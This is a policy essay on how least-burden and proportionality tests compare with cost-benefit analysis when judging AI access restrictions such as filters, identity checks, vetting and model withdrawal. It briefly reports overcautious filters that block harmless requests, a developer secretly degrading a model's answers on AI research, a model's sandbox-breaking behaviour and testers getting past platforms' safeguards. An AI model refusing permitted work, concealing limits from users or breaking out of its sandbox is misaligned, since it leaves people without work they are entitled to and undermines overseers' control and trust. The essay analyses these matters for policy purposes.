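# Proportionate restrictions on AI access and the limits of cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic harms

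## AI access restrictions and the two tests applied to them

An AI access restriction limits who may use an AI model, for what purpose, or through which channel. Such restrictions range from an identity check to withdrawing a model from everyone. A capability restriction instead limits what a model can or will do for any user, as when a filter blocks help with making weapons. Access restrictions on whole models became central to AI policy in April 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited access to a small group of partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Willison (2026), a software developer writing that day, the company said that Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

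Arguments about restrictions on AI access usually rest on one of two tests. A least-burden duty requires whoever imposes a restriction to choose the control that burdens people least among those that achieve a set level of protection. That level is defined by how much remaining risk the decision-maker has decided to accept. A cost-benefit analysis compares the protection's benefits with its costs. The two tests are easy to confuse because they often lead to the same conclusion.

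### Kinds of restriction, from mild to severe

The mildest restriction in common use is the filter, a separate program that screens requests and blocks those in a forbidden area. Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, in June 2026. When a user's question triggered the filter, an older, weaker model answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the filters conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Filters also let some forbidden requests through. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators from the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four widely used AI platforms, each in under 12 hours of testing.

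The next restriction is the identity check, which relaxes the filter for people who prove who they are. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, runs such a scheme for computer security, and its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples. A user asks for working attack code for a published software flaw, to check that a repair holds. The default model refuses and offers a scanner or detection rules instead. For a verified defender, the same model writes the code and tries it on a dummy server, but it will not run the attack against a live machine. A third version, open only to users who pass stronger checks, will do that too. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less and does not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary one. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that the company was moving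 from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets to use them.

The line between access and capability restrictions therefore depends on whether anyone can have the limit lifted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model. Everybody can use it with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and organisations can apply for the version without them, so those safeguards are part of an access restriction. The same release also includes a purer capability restriction, which vetting does not lift. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, during training, Anthropic held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as designing better language-model architectures.

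Vetted-only access reserves a whole model for approved users, as with Mythos. Either the developer or a government can approve them. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to offer its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved.

A developer may also withhold a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and remove its refusals. Withholding them restricts users more than a filter does, because it rules out private use and close inspection. But filters, identity checks and vetting are of little use if the weights are available. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) write in *Mapping AI Policy* that the spread of open-weight models can ease worries about concentrated power but makes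 malicious users harder to stop and rules harder to enforce.

Suspension takes a released model away from people who have built work around it. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a US directive against their use by foreign nationals. Limits on development go further, because they prevent a model from being built or improved. Governments can impose these limits indirectly, by controlling the sale of advanced chips, or directly, by using a power to halt a developer's work.

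This ordering is rough because it ranks restrictions only by how much they take from each person restricted. The number of people affected and the length of the restriction also matter. A filter that blocks biology students for years may do more total harm than a two-week suspension.

### Who imposes restrictions and who bears them

Developers impose most of these limits on their own products. Governments have begun to impose limits too, sometimes in ways that make it unclear who is responsible. OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol at the administration's request but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. O'Brien noted that an executive order of June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, with participation described as voluntary. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* found that companies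 were eager to join the administration's list of "trusted partners" but unclear about how it worked. Whether a company or a government decided on a restriction matters legally, because public-law duties of restraint bind governments but mostly leave companies free to turn customers away.

A government can also choose whom to regulate. Curl and Rozenshtein map seven groups of possible targets, from chip designers through model developers to end users. Rules for chip makers are less precise because a chip maker cannot know what a chip will be used for. Rules closer to the user can restrict a harmful use without restricting others, but they require monitoring what people do. Separating harmful uses from beneficial ones is especially hard in biology, where the same detailed knowledge of viruses can help make a weapon or a vaccine.

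The burden extends beyond the company that adds the control. Developers lose sales and pay for compliance, and Curl and Rozenshtein observe that developers typically pass the compliance costs on to consumers. (Waiting for harm and compensating afterwards burdens the victims first.) Ordinary users face mistaken refusals. Defenders of computer networks also lose time to refusals and to the vetting that would lift them. They may give up some privacy as well, because data from Mythos models is kept for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

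Blocks affecting researchers have fallen quickly. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. With Fable 5.2 in November, blocks of all kinds fell by a further 55% or so from the previous version, and Help Net Security reported the company's claim that the safeguards were as robust as before. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed that claim. If it is right, much of the earlier blocking added no protection.

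When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it altered the model's answers to certain questions about language-model research without telling users, so some researchers did not know they were restricted. The reported purpose was to stop competitors from using Fable to build rival systems, so preventing disasters is not the only reason developers restrict access. Anthropic withdrew the measure on 10 June, and in Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026), company executive Edwin Arbus conceded that the secrecy had been a mistake. A hidden limit burdens users more than a visible one with the same reach, because people who do not know about it cannot contest it or take their work elsewhere.

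People abroad can lose access whatever their purpose. The June directive restricted access by nationality, so it treated a hospital's security team in another country the same as a criminal there. Anthropic's own vetting uses different criteria. Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, but most of the world's defenders are still not included.

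### A bridge, a weight limit and a closure

Suppose engineers find a cracked beam in a town's bridge. The council can leave the bridge open, ban heavy lorries or close it. The council's level of protection is the risk it has decided to accept, which is a chance of collapse of at most 1 in 1,000 a year.

To compare the options in money, the council multiplies each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected value. If a collapse would cost $100 million, counting deaths and damage, and the open bridge has a 1 in 100 chance of collapsing in a year, the expected loss is 0.01 × $100 million = $1 million a year. The table uses invented figures and adds each option's yearly burden to its expected loss, first for a collapse that costs $100 million and then for one that costs $5 billion because the bridge stands above a chemical works.

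| Option | Burden per year | Chance of collapse per year | Total if a collapse costs $100 million | Total if a collapse costs $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave open | none | 1 in 100 | $1 million | $50 million |
| Ban heavy lorries | $0.2 million | 1 in 1,000 | $0.3 million | $5.2 million |
| Close | $3 million | none | $3 million | $3 million |

With the smaller loss, both tests favour the weight limit, because it reaches the council's level of protection with less burden than closure and has the lowest total cost.

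If the chemical works is under the bridge, the two tests give different results. Closure is then the cheapest option overall, because the 1 in 1,000 risk that remains under the weight limit has an expected cost of $5 million a year. Closure therefore passes the cost-benefit test, but it fails the least-burden duty because the less burdensome weight limit still meets the level the council set.

A restriction can also pass the least-burden duty but fail the cost-benefit test. In the example of the $100 million collapse, if the whole deck were rotten, cars would be as dangerous as lorries and a weight limit would achieve nothing. Closure would then be the only option that met the level of protection, so it would satisfy the least-burden duty. It would fail the cost-benefit test because the town would pay $3 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $1 million.

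Both conflicts come from the fixed level of protection. A least-burden duty takes that level as given and governs the choice of means, so a council that sets the level carelessly can follow the duty and still end up with far too much risk or far too much safety. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, draws a similar distinction between two methods that US agencies use. In cost-effectiveness analysis, an agency fixes a target and looks for the cheapest way to reach it. In benefit-cost analysis, it must also show that the benefits exceed the costs. The least-burden duty resembles cost-effectiveness analysis, but it considers the burden on the people restricted, whereas an economist adds up everybody's costs, including those of the body that runs the control. An identity check can therefore be the less burdensome measure for defenders even when it costs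 a developer more than refusing everyone.

Refusing every request for attack code is like closing the bridge, and checking the requester's identity is like setting a weight limit. Two tests apply to the refusal, and evidence that settles one may not settle the other. Under a least-burden duty, the refusal is justified only if an identity check would not keep attackers out well enough to meet the chosen level of protection. Under cost-benefit analysis, it is justified only if the attacks it prevents would do more harm than the flaws that defenders repair later, or never, because of it.

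### Two scales of catastrophe

Two risks can have the same expected value but very different consequences, which matters a great deal for AI. A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion both have an expected loss of $1 million. A large company could absorb a $1 million loss every year, but no company could survive losing $1 trillion. People who think the second risk deserves special treatment usually call it catastrophic, a word that has two very different meanings in this field.

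Recent US bills set a low threshold for catastrophic harm. The proposed FRONTIER Act would treat a risk as catastrophic if it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in property damage, in a single incident, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. Phillips-Robins reserves the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He cites another scholar who would exclude a disaster with ten thousand deaths but include one with ten million. Those figures are 200 and 200,000 times the bill's threshold for deaths.

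The least severe events the bills cover are about as bad as a serious air crash or a damaging storm, which insurers and safety regulators routinely price. Even if extinction has no meaningful price, it does not follow that a 50-casualty incident has none. However, the bills set a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so the same clause covers both losses of this size and the loss of millions of lives, and a single method of valuation may not suit both.

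### Unquantified, unquantifiable and catastrophic

A harm is unquantified if nobody has put a number on it, and unquantifiable if nobody could put a defensible number on it because its probability or size is unknown or because what would be lost has no price. A harm is catastrophic if it is large enough on the scale being used. These properties are separate, but people debating AI restrictions often confuse them.

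Mistaken refusals cause harm that has not been quantified but is not catastrophic. Infobae noted that Arbus did not say how many conversations Anthropic's filters had affected, but the company could presumably count the blocks and sample them for errors.

For the second, Phillips-Robins quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some future events, such as the price of copper twenty years ahead. A bad copper price can ruin some firms, but it doesn't threaten civilisation. A strike by a very large asteroid would be catastrophic, but astronomers can estimate how often such strikes happen from craters and surveys of orbits.

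Phillips-Robins doubts that the unquantifiable category has any place in practical policy. He argues that officials must choose, even if they choose to do nothing, so every decision implies some view of the odds. He quotes the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, who disagree and hold that attaching probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots misleads everyone involved. Phillips-Robins's argument falls short because a decision can imply a range of probabilities without the official having grounds for it. If a council closes its bridge, an observer can work out how likely collapse would have to be to justify the closure, but not whether the council had grounds for thinking it that likely or was guessing.

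The difference matters because a missing number calls for a different response in each case. Phillips-Robins pointed out in 2022 that no public regulatory assessment had tried to calculate the value of preventing bioterrorist attacks or of regulating hostile artificial general intelligence. This shows that the harms were unquantified. An agency could respond by attempting the calculation, which is the only way to find out how much of the harm cannot be quantified.

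## What the duty to choose the least burdensome effective control requires

A duty to choose the least burdensome effective control appears to spare officials from putting a price on catastrophe. Once they have set a level of protection, they need to know which controls reach it and which of those burdens people least. Some legislatures have written this duty into laws on AI, but it is much older than those laws. Courts in Europe and Canada apply it as one part of the proportionality test, which they use to decide whether a public authority has restricted people's freedom too much.

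A restriction passes the proportionality test if it contributes to a legitimate aim (suitability), no less burdensome measure would reach that aim equally well (necessity), and its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit (balance). The duty to choose the least burdensome effective control is the necessity part of this test, with the aim expressed as a level of protection.

### How courts developed the test

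Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set out a strict version of this duty in its *Apotheken-decision* (1958), which struck down a Bavarian rule that allowed a new pharmacy only if the public needed it and nearby pharmacies could still make a living. The court ranked restrictions on working life by how deeply they interfere with a person's choice of job. Rules about how people do their work interfere least. Conditions that applicants can meet through their own efforts, such as training, interfere more. Conditions that applicants cannot influence, such as whether the district already has enough pharmacies, interfere most. A legislature may move up a level only if it can show that milder rules would very probably fail to control the danger.

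AI access restrictions can be ranked in much the same way. A ban on certain uses regulates conduct. A credential check sets a condition that a security engineer can meet, while the nationality rule in the US directive of June 2026 set one she could do nothing to meet.

The German judges distrusted the harshest conditions partly because they suspected that such rules protect established businesses from competition. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) makes a similar argument about online platforms that block AI agents (programs that act for a user). It would hold private platforms to the three-part test so that they could not use security as a pretext for shutting out rivals. Anthropic's hidden limit on language-model research would have been hard to defend under such a rule, because the limit's reported purpose was to hold back competitors.

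Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union applies the principle to the Union's own measures, which must not exceed what is necessary to achieve the treaties' objectives. The European Court of Justice had already set out the parts of the test in *Regina v Minister of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food* (1990), known as Fedesa, in which makers of veterinary drugs challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The court held that a ban must be appropriate and necessary. Lawmakers who can choose between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous, and its disadvantages must not be disproportionate to its aims.

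The judges then made the test much easier to pass. Lawmakers had wide discretion over farm policy, so a court could overturn a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". The ban survived even though national authorities disagreed about whether the hormones were dangerous. According to Max-EuP 2012's *Principle of Proportionality*, an entry in an encyclopaedia of European private law, critics have complained since the 1990s that the court neglects the balancing step and leaves EU institutions too much discretion. If courts treated AI policy like farm policy, they would be equally lenient toward a government that restricted an AI model while experts disagreed about the danger.

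Canada's version of the test comes from *R. v. Oakes*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision on when a government may limit a right in the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The government's objective must first be important enough to justify limiting a right. The measure must then be rationally connected to the objective, impair the right "as little as possible" and do enough good to outweigh its harm.

The court loosened the middle requirement within months. Simon Fraser University notes that in the Edwards Books case the judges allowed legislatures a reasonable margin instead of a precise line. Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1*, a guide to the case law, says there must now be no less restrictive way to achieve the objective "in a real and substantial manner". A milder measure can therefore count as an alternative even if it works slightly less well.

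### The rule stated formally

Suppose each available control m gives protection p(m), which is the probability that the harm does not happen within a year. Let b(m) be the burden on the people restricted and p* the level of protection that the decision-maker has set. The two tests can then be written as follows:

- **Least-burden duty:** among the controls with p(m) ≥ p*, choose the one with the smallest b(m).
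- **Cost-benefit analysis:** choose the control with the largest v(m) − c(m), where v(m) is the money value of the harm it prevents and c(m) is its cost to everybody.

Only the least-burden duty uses a set level of protection, p*. In cost-benefit analysis, the level of protection results from the calculation, so it changes whenever the stakes change. At the town's cracked bridge, a larger possible loss moved the result of cost-benefit analysis from p = 0.999 (the weight limit) to p = 1 (closure), while p* stayed where the council had set it. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets the EU's AI law in a way that resembles the least-burden duty. On that reading, the drafters meant each system to go in the lowest risk class that keeps its risk, balanced against its intended use, at or below an acceptable level.

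The duty can't be used to choose a control if none of them reaches p*. This could happen with AI if a model's weights are already public, because withdrawing the model from the developer's own service would not stop anyone who has a copy. The decision-maker would then have to accept more risk or look for a control of another kind, such as stronger defences against attack.

The formal rule compares a milder alternative with p*, but courts often compare it with the measure under challenge. Under the second comparison, a measure m fails only if another control gives at least p(m) with less burden. Closing the bridge fails under the formal rule because the weight limit reaches the council's level. It passes under the second comparison because no milder option removes the whole risk. A government that wants to suspend an AI model would therefore much rather defend the claim that nothing milder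 is as safe as suspension than the claim that nothing milder is safe enough.

### Four standards that sound alike

Lawyers and economists use several phrases for rules of this kind, and the differences can decide a case.

| Standard | Level of protection | Whose burden counts | What the decision-maker must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive means | Fixed first | The people restricted | The mildest measure that reaches the level |
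| Narrow tailoring | Chosen by the government, with little review | The people restricted | Any measure that is not much broader than needed |
| Cost-effectiveness | Fixed first | Everyone, including whoever runs the control | The cheapest measure that reaches the level |
| Reasonableness | Depends on what more safety would cost | Everyone | A measure whose costs and benefits it can defend |

American free-speech law shows how much the first two standards differ. After complaints about loud concerts at a bandshell in Central Park, New York City required performers to use the city's sound system and technician. Rock Against Racism, which staged concerts there, sued. An appeals court sided with the group because the city had not shown that its rule was the least intrusive way to control the volume.

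In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision. The majority held that a rule about the time, place or manner of speech must be narrowly tailored but "need not be the least restrictive or least intrusive means". Such a rule is narrowly tailored if the government would serve its interest less effectively without it and if it is not substantially broader than necessary. The majority kept a stricter standard for rules that target the content of speech. The court had applied that standard a year earlier when it struck down a ban on displaying signs critical of foreign governments, partly because a less restrictive alternative was available.

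Justice Thurgood Marshall, who dissented with two colleagues, thought the majority had made narrow tailoring meaningless. New York could have punished performers who were too loud under a noise ordinance it already had but chose not to enforce. The National Park Service measured sound at the edge of its events, spoke to the organisers and turned off the power if necessary. Marshall warned that the majority's reasoning would allow a city to ban handbills to prevent litter. The majority replied that a handbill ban would still fail, because it would suppress a great deal of speech that causes no litter.

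The same argument would apply if a government ordered an AI developer to refuse all requests for attack code and courts treated the order as a limit on the manner of speech. If most of the requests came from people defending their own networks, the order would resemble the handbill ban and could fail even narrow tailoring. If defenders sent only a small share, the order would probably survive narrow tailoring, but it would still fail a least-restrictive-means standard if an identity check kept out enough attackers.

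Cost-effectiveness also starts from a fixed level, although it counts the developer's costs as well as the users'. Reasonableness has no fixed level. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) defends the reasonableness standard against a draft of the EU law that would have required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible". Taken literally, that phrase allows no stopping point, since a provider can nearly always spend more on safety. The article argues that companies would stop somewhere anyway without having to explain why, whereas a reasonableness standard would require them to justify the stopping point by its costs and benefits. This is a good argument against a duty with no limit, but it is weaker against a duty with a fixed level, which has a stopping point and lets an inspector check compliance without reopening the question of how much safety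 is worth.

### When the milder control works slightly less well

Critics of the necessity test point out that two real controls rarely protect equally well. Suppose that refusing every request for attack code stops 99% of attackers and that an identity check stops 97%. If an alternative has to be equally effective, the refusal is necessary no matter how many defenders it burdens. This strict test rules out a measure only when a less burdensome alternative protects at least as well, so it may rule out very few. A looser test lets a court treat 97% as good enough, but to reach that conclusion the court has to decide whether stopping the other 2% of attackers is worth the burden on defenders, which is the same judgment it would make in the balancing step.

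Marshall accepted this description and saw nothing wrong with it. By his account, judges in the older free-speech cases had always asked whether a rule's greater effectiveness outweighed the extra burden on speech. The Canadian record also fits the critics' view. Department of Justice Canada lists only one case in which the Supreme Court found that a measure impaired a right as little as necessary and then rejected it at the final balancing. Canadian judges may do most of their balancing at the necessity step, or the benefits of measures that pass that step may usually justify their burdens. We can't distinguish between these explanations by counting outcomes.

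Setting the required level of protection in advance answers much of this objection. If a regulator has decided that stopping 95% of attackers is enough, both controls qualify and the refusal fails because it is more burdensome. The court does not have to decide how much the difference between 97% and 99% is worth. The regulator still had to weigh safety against burden, but it did so openly when it chose 95%.

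The strict version also rules out more than its critics suggest. If Anthropic is right that Fable 5.2 blocks far less without weakening safeguards, and if the company could have built the better filter sooner, the old filter would have failed even the strict test. Filters often block more than they need to because developers build them quickly and learn only later which blocks stop anything dangerous.

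### Who sets the level, and whose burden counts

Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk before the controls are compared has a lot of power. A government that wants to withdraw a model from everyone can declare that it will accept no risk, and then withdrawal is the only control that qualifies. In *Ward*, the appeals court proposed milder ways of controlling noise, and the majority held that the court had merely disagreed with the city about how strictly to limit the volume and by what means. Marshall replied that if judges may not examine how much control is appropriate, they cannot tell whether a rule burdens more speech than it needs to.

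Courts have developed some protection against this. In Canada, a government must define its objective precisely, not simply describe the means it has chosen. It could therefore give its objective as "preventing attacks on hospitals and power grids" but not as "keeping foreign nationals off the model". Under EU law, a measure is suitable only if the authority pursues its aim consistently and systematically (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*). A regulator that tolerates one developer's model would struggle to justify demanding zero risk from another developer's equally dangerous model.

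These rules make the level of protection harder to manipulate, but they don't help a regulator choose the right level. A regulator could set a precise level, apply it consistently and still allow far too much pandemic risk. Judges applying the necessity test would not catch this, because they check only whether a restriction is too burdensome. A regulator needs another method to tell whether the level is too low.

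The burden b(m) is also hard to express as a single number, because controls affect different groups in different ways. Refusing all requests for attack code makes every defender lose some time. An identity check spares most of them that delay, but it reduces their privacy and excludes people who cannot prove who they are. A nationality rule denies access to all foreigners and places no burden on citizens. If one control is at least as mild as another for every group, officials can rank the two without a common scale. Otherwise, they have to decide how much lost time among many people equals a complete loss of access for a few.

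The German court ranked restrictions by kind, so that a condition people can meet is always milder than one they cannot. This gives judges a definite rule to apply and avoids adding up different people's losses. But it ignores how many people each restriction affects, so a nationality rule that excluded a hundred people would rank as harsher than an identity check that delayed ten million.

### Alexy's weight formula

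If necessity cannot settle the close cases, the balancing step has to. Robert Alexy, a German legal philosopher who died in September 2026, tried to show that judges can balance in a rational way and do not simply follow their preferences. His weight formula compares two principles, here the freedom that a restriction limits (1) and the protection that it is meant to provide (2):

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

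I₁ is how seriously the restriction interferes with the freedom, and I₂ is how seriously the protection would suffer without the restriction. A is the importance of each principle in the abstract, and R is the reliability of the evidence on each side. Alexy scored interference and importance as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. Evidence scores 1 if it is certain, ½ if it is plausible and ¼ if it is merely not evidently false. The freedom prevails if W is above 1, and the restriction is justified if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the legislature may decide either way.

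Suppose it is certain (1) that refusing all attack code interferes moderately (2) with defenders, but only plausible (½) that computer security would suffer seriously (4) without the refusal. If the two principles are equally important in the abstract, the A terms cancel and W = (2 × 1) / (4 × ½) = 1, so the legislature is free to choose.

This result depends on the spacing of Alexy's grades. If the grades were 1, 2 and 3, W would be 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3, and the defenders would win. If they were 1, 3 and 9, W would be 3 / 4.5, or about 0.7, and the refusal would be justified. The facts are identical in all three calculations, and nobody can measure which spacing is correct. Alexy's supporters can reply that the numbers only illustrate a way of reasoning, and that lawyers do call some interferences light and others serious. The formula is useful as a guide to reasoning, because a judge who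 follows it has to state how bad the harm is separately from how good the evidence is. But in a close case the arithmetic adds nothing to the judge's view of the grades.

The scale works especially badly for catastrophes, because an incident that kills 50 people and one that kills ten million could both receive the top score of 4. Alexy also proposed a finer scale with nine grades, but its highest value is only 256 times its lowest, while ten million deaths are 200,000 times as many as 50. The scores for evidence don't go low enough. The lowest is ¼, so a disaster that is barely more than conceivable counts for a quarter as much as a certain one, and a judge who used the formula mechanically could justify severe restrictions on very thin evidence.

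### Applying the test to evaluations of AI models

Mougan and colleagues have made the most detailed attempt so far to apply all three parts of the test to AI. They apply it to evaluations, which measure what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and the regulator has to decide how much evaluation it can fairly demand. Several of the paper's contributors work at the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these models, but the Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) includes a disclaimer that the paper does not represent the Commission's views.

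In their scheme, an evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about a specific risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect changes in the model's ability, relate closely to the harm in question and meet the standards of measurement science. To judge necessity, the regulator compares evaluations by how much they intrude on the provider's business and how much computing power, time and staff they need. An evaluation is necessary if no other gives at least as much information for less burden. The evaluations that pass form a Pareto frontier, along which more information always comes with more burden. In the balancing step, the regulator picks an evaluation from this frontier, taking into account how risky the model seems, how certain that estimate is and how large the provider is.

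The paper's example is an attacker who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Mougan and colleagues compare three existing methods:

- HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model a lot of help by directing it to the code that contains planted flaws. A model that fails even so is unlikely to succeed in reality, but a model that passes may not be dangerous.
- BountyBench comes closer to the working conditions of human experts and covers more kinds of task, but testers have to set up and coordinate several systems.
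- CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence. It also appears to be the most expensive.

Each method includes some evaluations that pass the necessity step, because no less burdensome evaluation provides as much information. The regulator might therefore start with HonestCyberEval and require the others only if it saw signs of higher risk.

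The necessity step eliminated none of the three methods, so the choice depended on balancing, much as critics of the test would predict. Mougan and colleagues call the final choice a normative judgment. They also list the meaning of "equally effective" among the unsolved research problems, since one evaluation can reveal more than another about one aspect of a risk and less about a different aspect. The example contains no measurements of information or burden, so it illustrates the method without testing it.

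A regulator could not apply the scheme to access restrictions without changes. An evaluation is effective if it provides information about a risk, while a restriction is effective if it reduces the risk. Researchers can compare two evaluations by running both on the same model, but they cannot try two access rules on the same attackers, who may respond to either rule by switching to another company's model. Researchers also rarely find out which attacks a rule prevented.

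An evaluation mostly burdens the provider, whose use of staff and computing power is fairly easy to measure. A restriction also burdens defenders, researchers and people abroad, who usually have no say in the decision and whose losses are harder to compare.

A least-burden duty also requires the regulator to set the level of protection first and then look for the mildest control that reaches it. In the scheme for evaluations, by contrast, the regulator decides how much information it wants only after seeing how much each amount would burden the provider. If it chose access restrictions that way, the level of protection would depend on the burden, as it does in cost-benefit analysis.

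Starting with the mildest option is also much safer for evaluations than for access rules. A provider can follow an inconclusive cheap test with a better one before releasing the model, but the first sign that an access rule is too weak may be a successful attack, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back. The German court's requirement to try milder rules first, unless they would very probably fail, has the same weakness. It worked for pharmacies because a mistake would have shown up gradually and Bavaria could have corrected it with a new law. When a harm would be sudden and irreversible, there is a case for starting with a strict restriction and loosening it as evidence comes in, which is roughly what Anthropic did with its biology filters.

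## Laws that already require restrained regulation of AI

Several laws already require governments to show restraint when they regulate AI. They use similar words, such as "necessary", "least burden" and "narrowly tailored", but only some of these laws would help a person who has lost access to a model.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it demands | Can a court enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | Necessary and appropriate measures against general-purpose models | Yes, mainly if the model's provider sues |
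| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | US federal agencies | The least burden on society that still meets the objective | No |
| Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, section 205 (1995) | US federal agencies that make costly rules | The least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome option, or an explanation | No |
| Executive Order 14365 (2025) | US federal officials | A "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI | No |
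| First Amendment | All US governments | Narrow tailoring, or the least restrictive means if a rule targets ideas | Yes |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) | Montana's state and local governments | Limits on computing that are demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored | Probably |

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The EU's lawmakers declare in the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, that the Act does not go beyond what is necessary for its objective. They add that duties on providers of general-purpose models should be proportionate to the type of provider. Recitals help judges interpret the articles but create no duties themselves.

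The binding rule on restricting models is Article 93 of the AI Act, which allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission can ask a provider to meet its ordinary obligations, such as documenting the model. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's supply, or to withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

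The condition about serious concern applies to risk reduction but not to withdrawal, so on a literal reading the Commission needs stronger grounds to demand a better filter than to take the model off the market. A court would probably reject that reading, because the word "necessary" covers all three kinds of measure and the EU treaty requires proportionality anyway. For example, if a provider had only failed to file some documents, a deadline and a fine would usually be enough.

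The procedure lets the Commission accept a less restrictive outcome. Its AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission may make the offer binding and close the case. The provider cannot insist on either step.

Article 93 covers access restrictions. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free, according to Springlex's unofficial annotated copy, *Article 93 Power to request measures*. The Commission could therefore ask a company to limit a model to vetted users or to stop offering its weights for download.

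A provider can challenge such a measure in the EU courts. Judges usually defer to the Commission on technical questions, as they deferred to lawmakers over the hormone ban in Fedesa, but they examine the Commission's procedure more closely. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court of Justice invalidated a Commission decision on the import of an electron microscope. The Court required the Commission to examine the relevant facts carefully and impartially, hear the party concerned and give adequate reasons. The AI Act adds rights borrowed from product-safety law, as a recital in Springlex (2024) explains. They include the right to at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, unless the matter is too urgent.

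Those rights belong to the provider. A hospital that depended on the model could challenge its withdrawal only by showing that the decision concerned it "directly and individually", which ordinary customers can rarely do. Article 93 took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*, and the Commission does not appear to have used it yet.

### Federal duties that no US court enforces

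Since 1993, the White House's *Executive Order #12866* has required each US federal agency to tailor its regulations "to impose the least burden on society" that is consistent with achieving their objectives. Agencies must count burdens on individuals, businesses and local governments, including the cumulative cost of other regulations. President Obama restated the clause in a 2011 order (Federal Register, 2011), and it remains in *EO12866 amended by EO14215*, The Regulatory Group's copy of the order as President Trump amended it in 2025.

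The order also requires agencies to choose the approach with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires another. An agency can follow both instructions by first using cost-benefit analysis to decide how much protection to seek, then looking for the least burdensome way to provide it. The president's budget office provides a guide to cost-benefit analysis called Circular A-4. For the cracked bridge above the chemical works, an agency would choose closure because it has the lowest total cost. It would then ask whether it could keep a footpath open without adding risk, but the least-burden clause would not require it to let lorries cross.

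Many AI access restrictions fall outside the order. It covers only statements "of general applicability and future effect" that an agency intends to have the force of law, so it does not cover an instruction to one developer about one model. It also exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but it does cover rules on exporting non-defence goods and services. The budget office reviews the important rules that the order covers and can send them back to the agency. People outside government cannot enforce the order against the United States, because section 10 gives them no right to do so.

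The U.S. Congress put a similar duty into a statute, but it is no easier to enforce. Section 205 of the *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995* applies when a proposed rule may make state, local and tribal governments, or the private sector, spend $100 million or more in a year, adjusted for inflation. The agency must consider a reasonable number of alternatives and choose the "least costly, most cost-effective or least burdensome" one that achieves the rule's objectives. The "or" lets the agency choose which of these standards to apply. If refusing all requests for attack code and checking users' identities would both meet the objective, the agency could defend refusal as the least costly option or identity checks as the least burdensome.

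An agency can also reject all of these options if it publishes an explanation. The Act excludes rules necessary for national security, which probably covers many limits on dangerous models. And because the $100 million threshold refers to spending, a rule that removed access to a model could impose large losses on users without reaching it.

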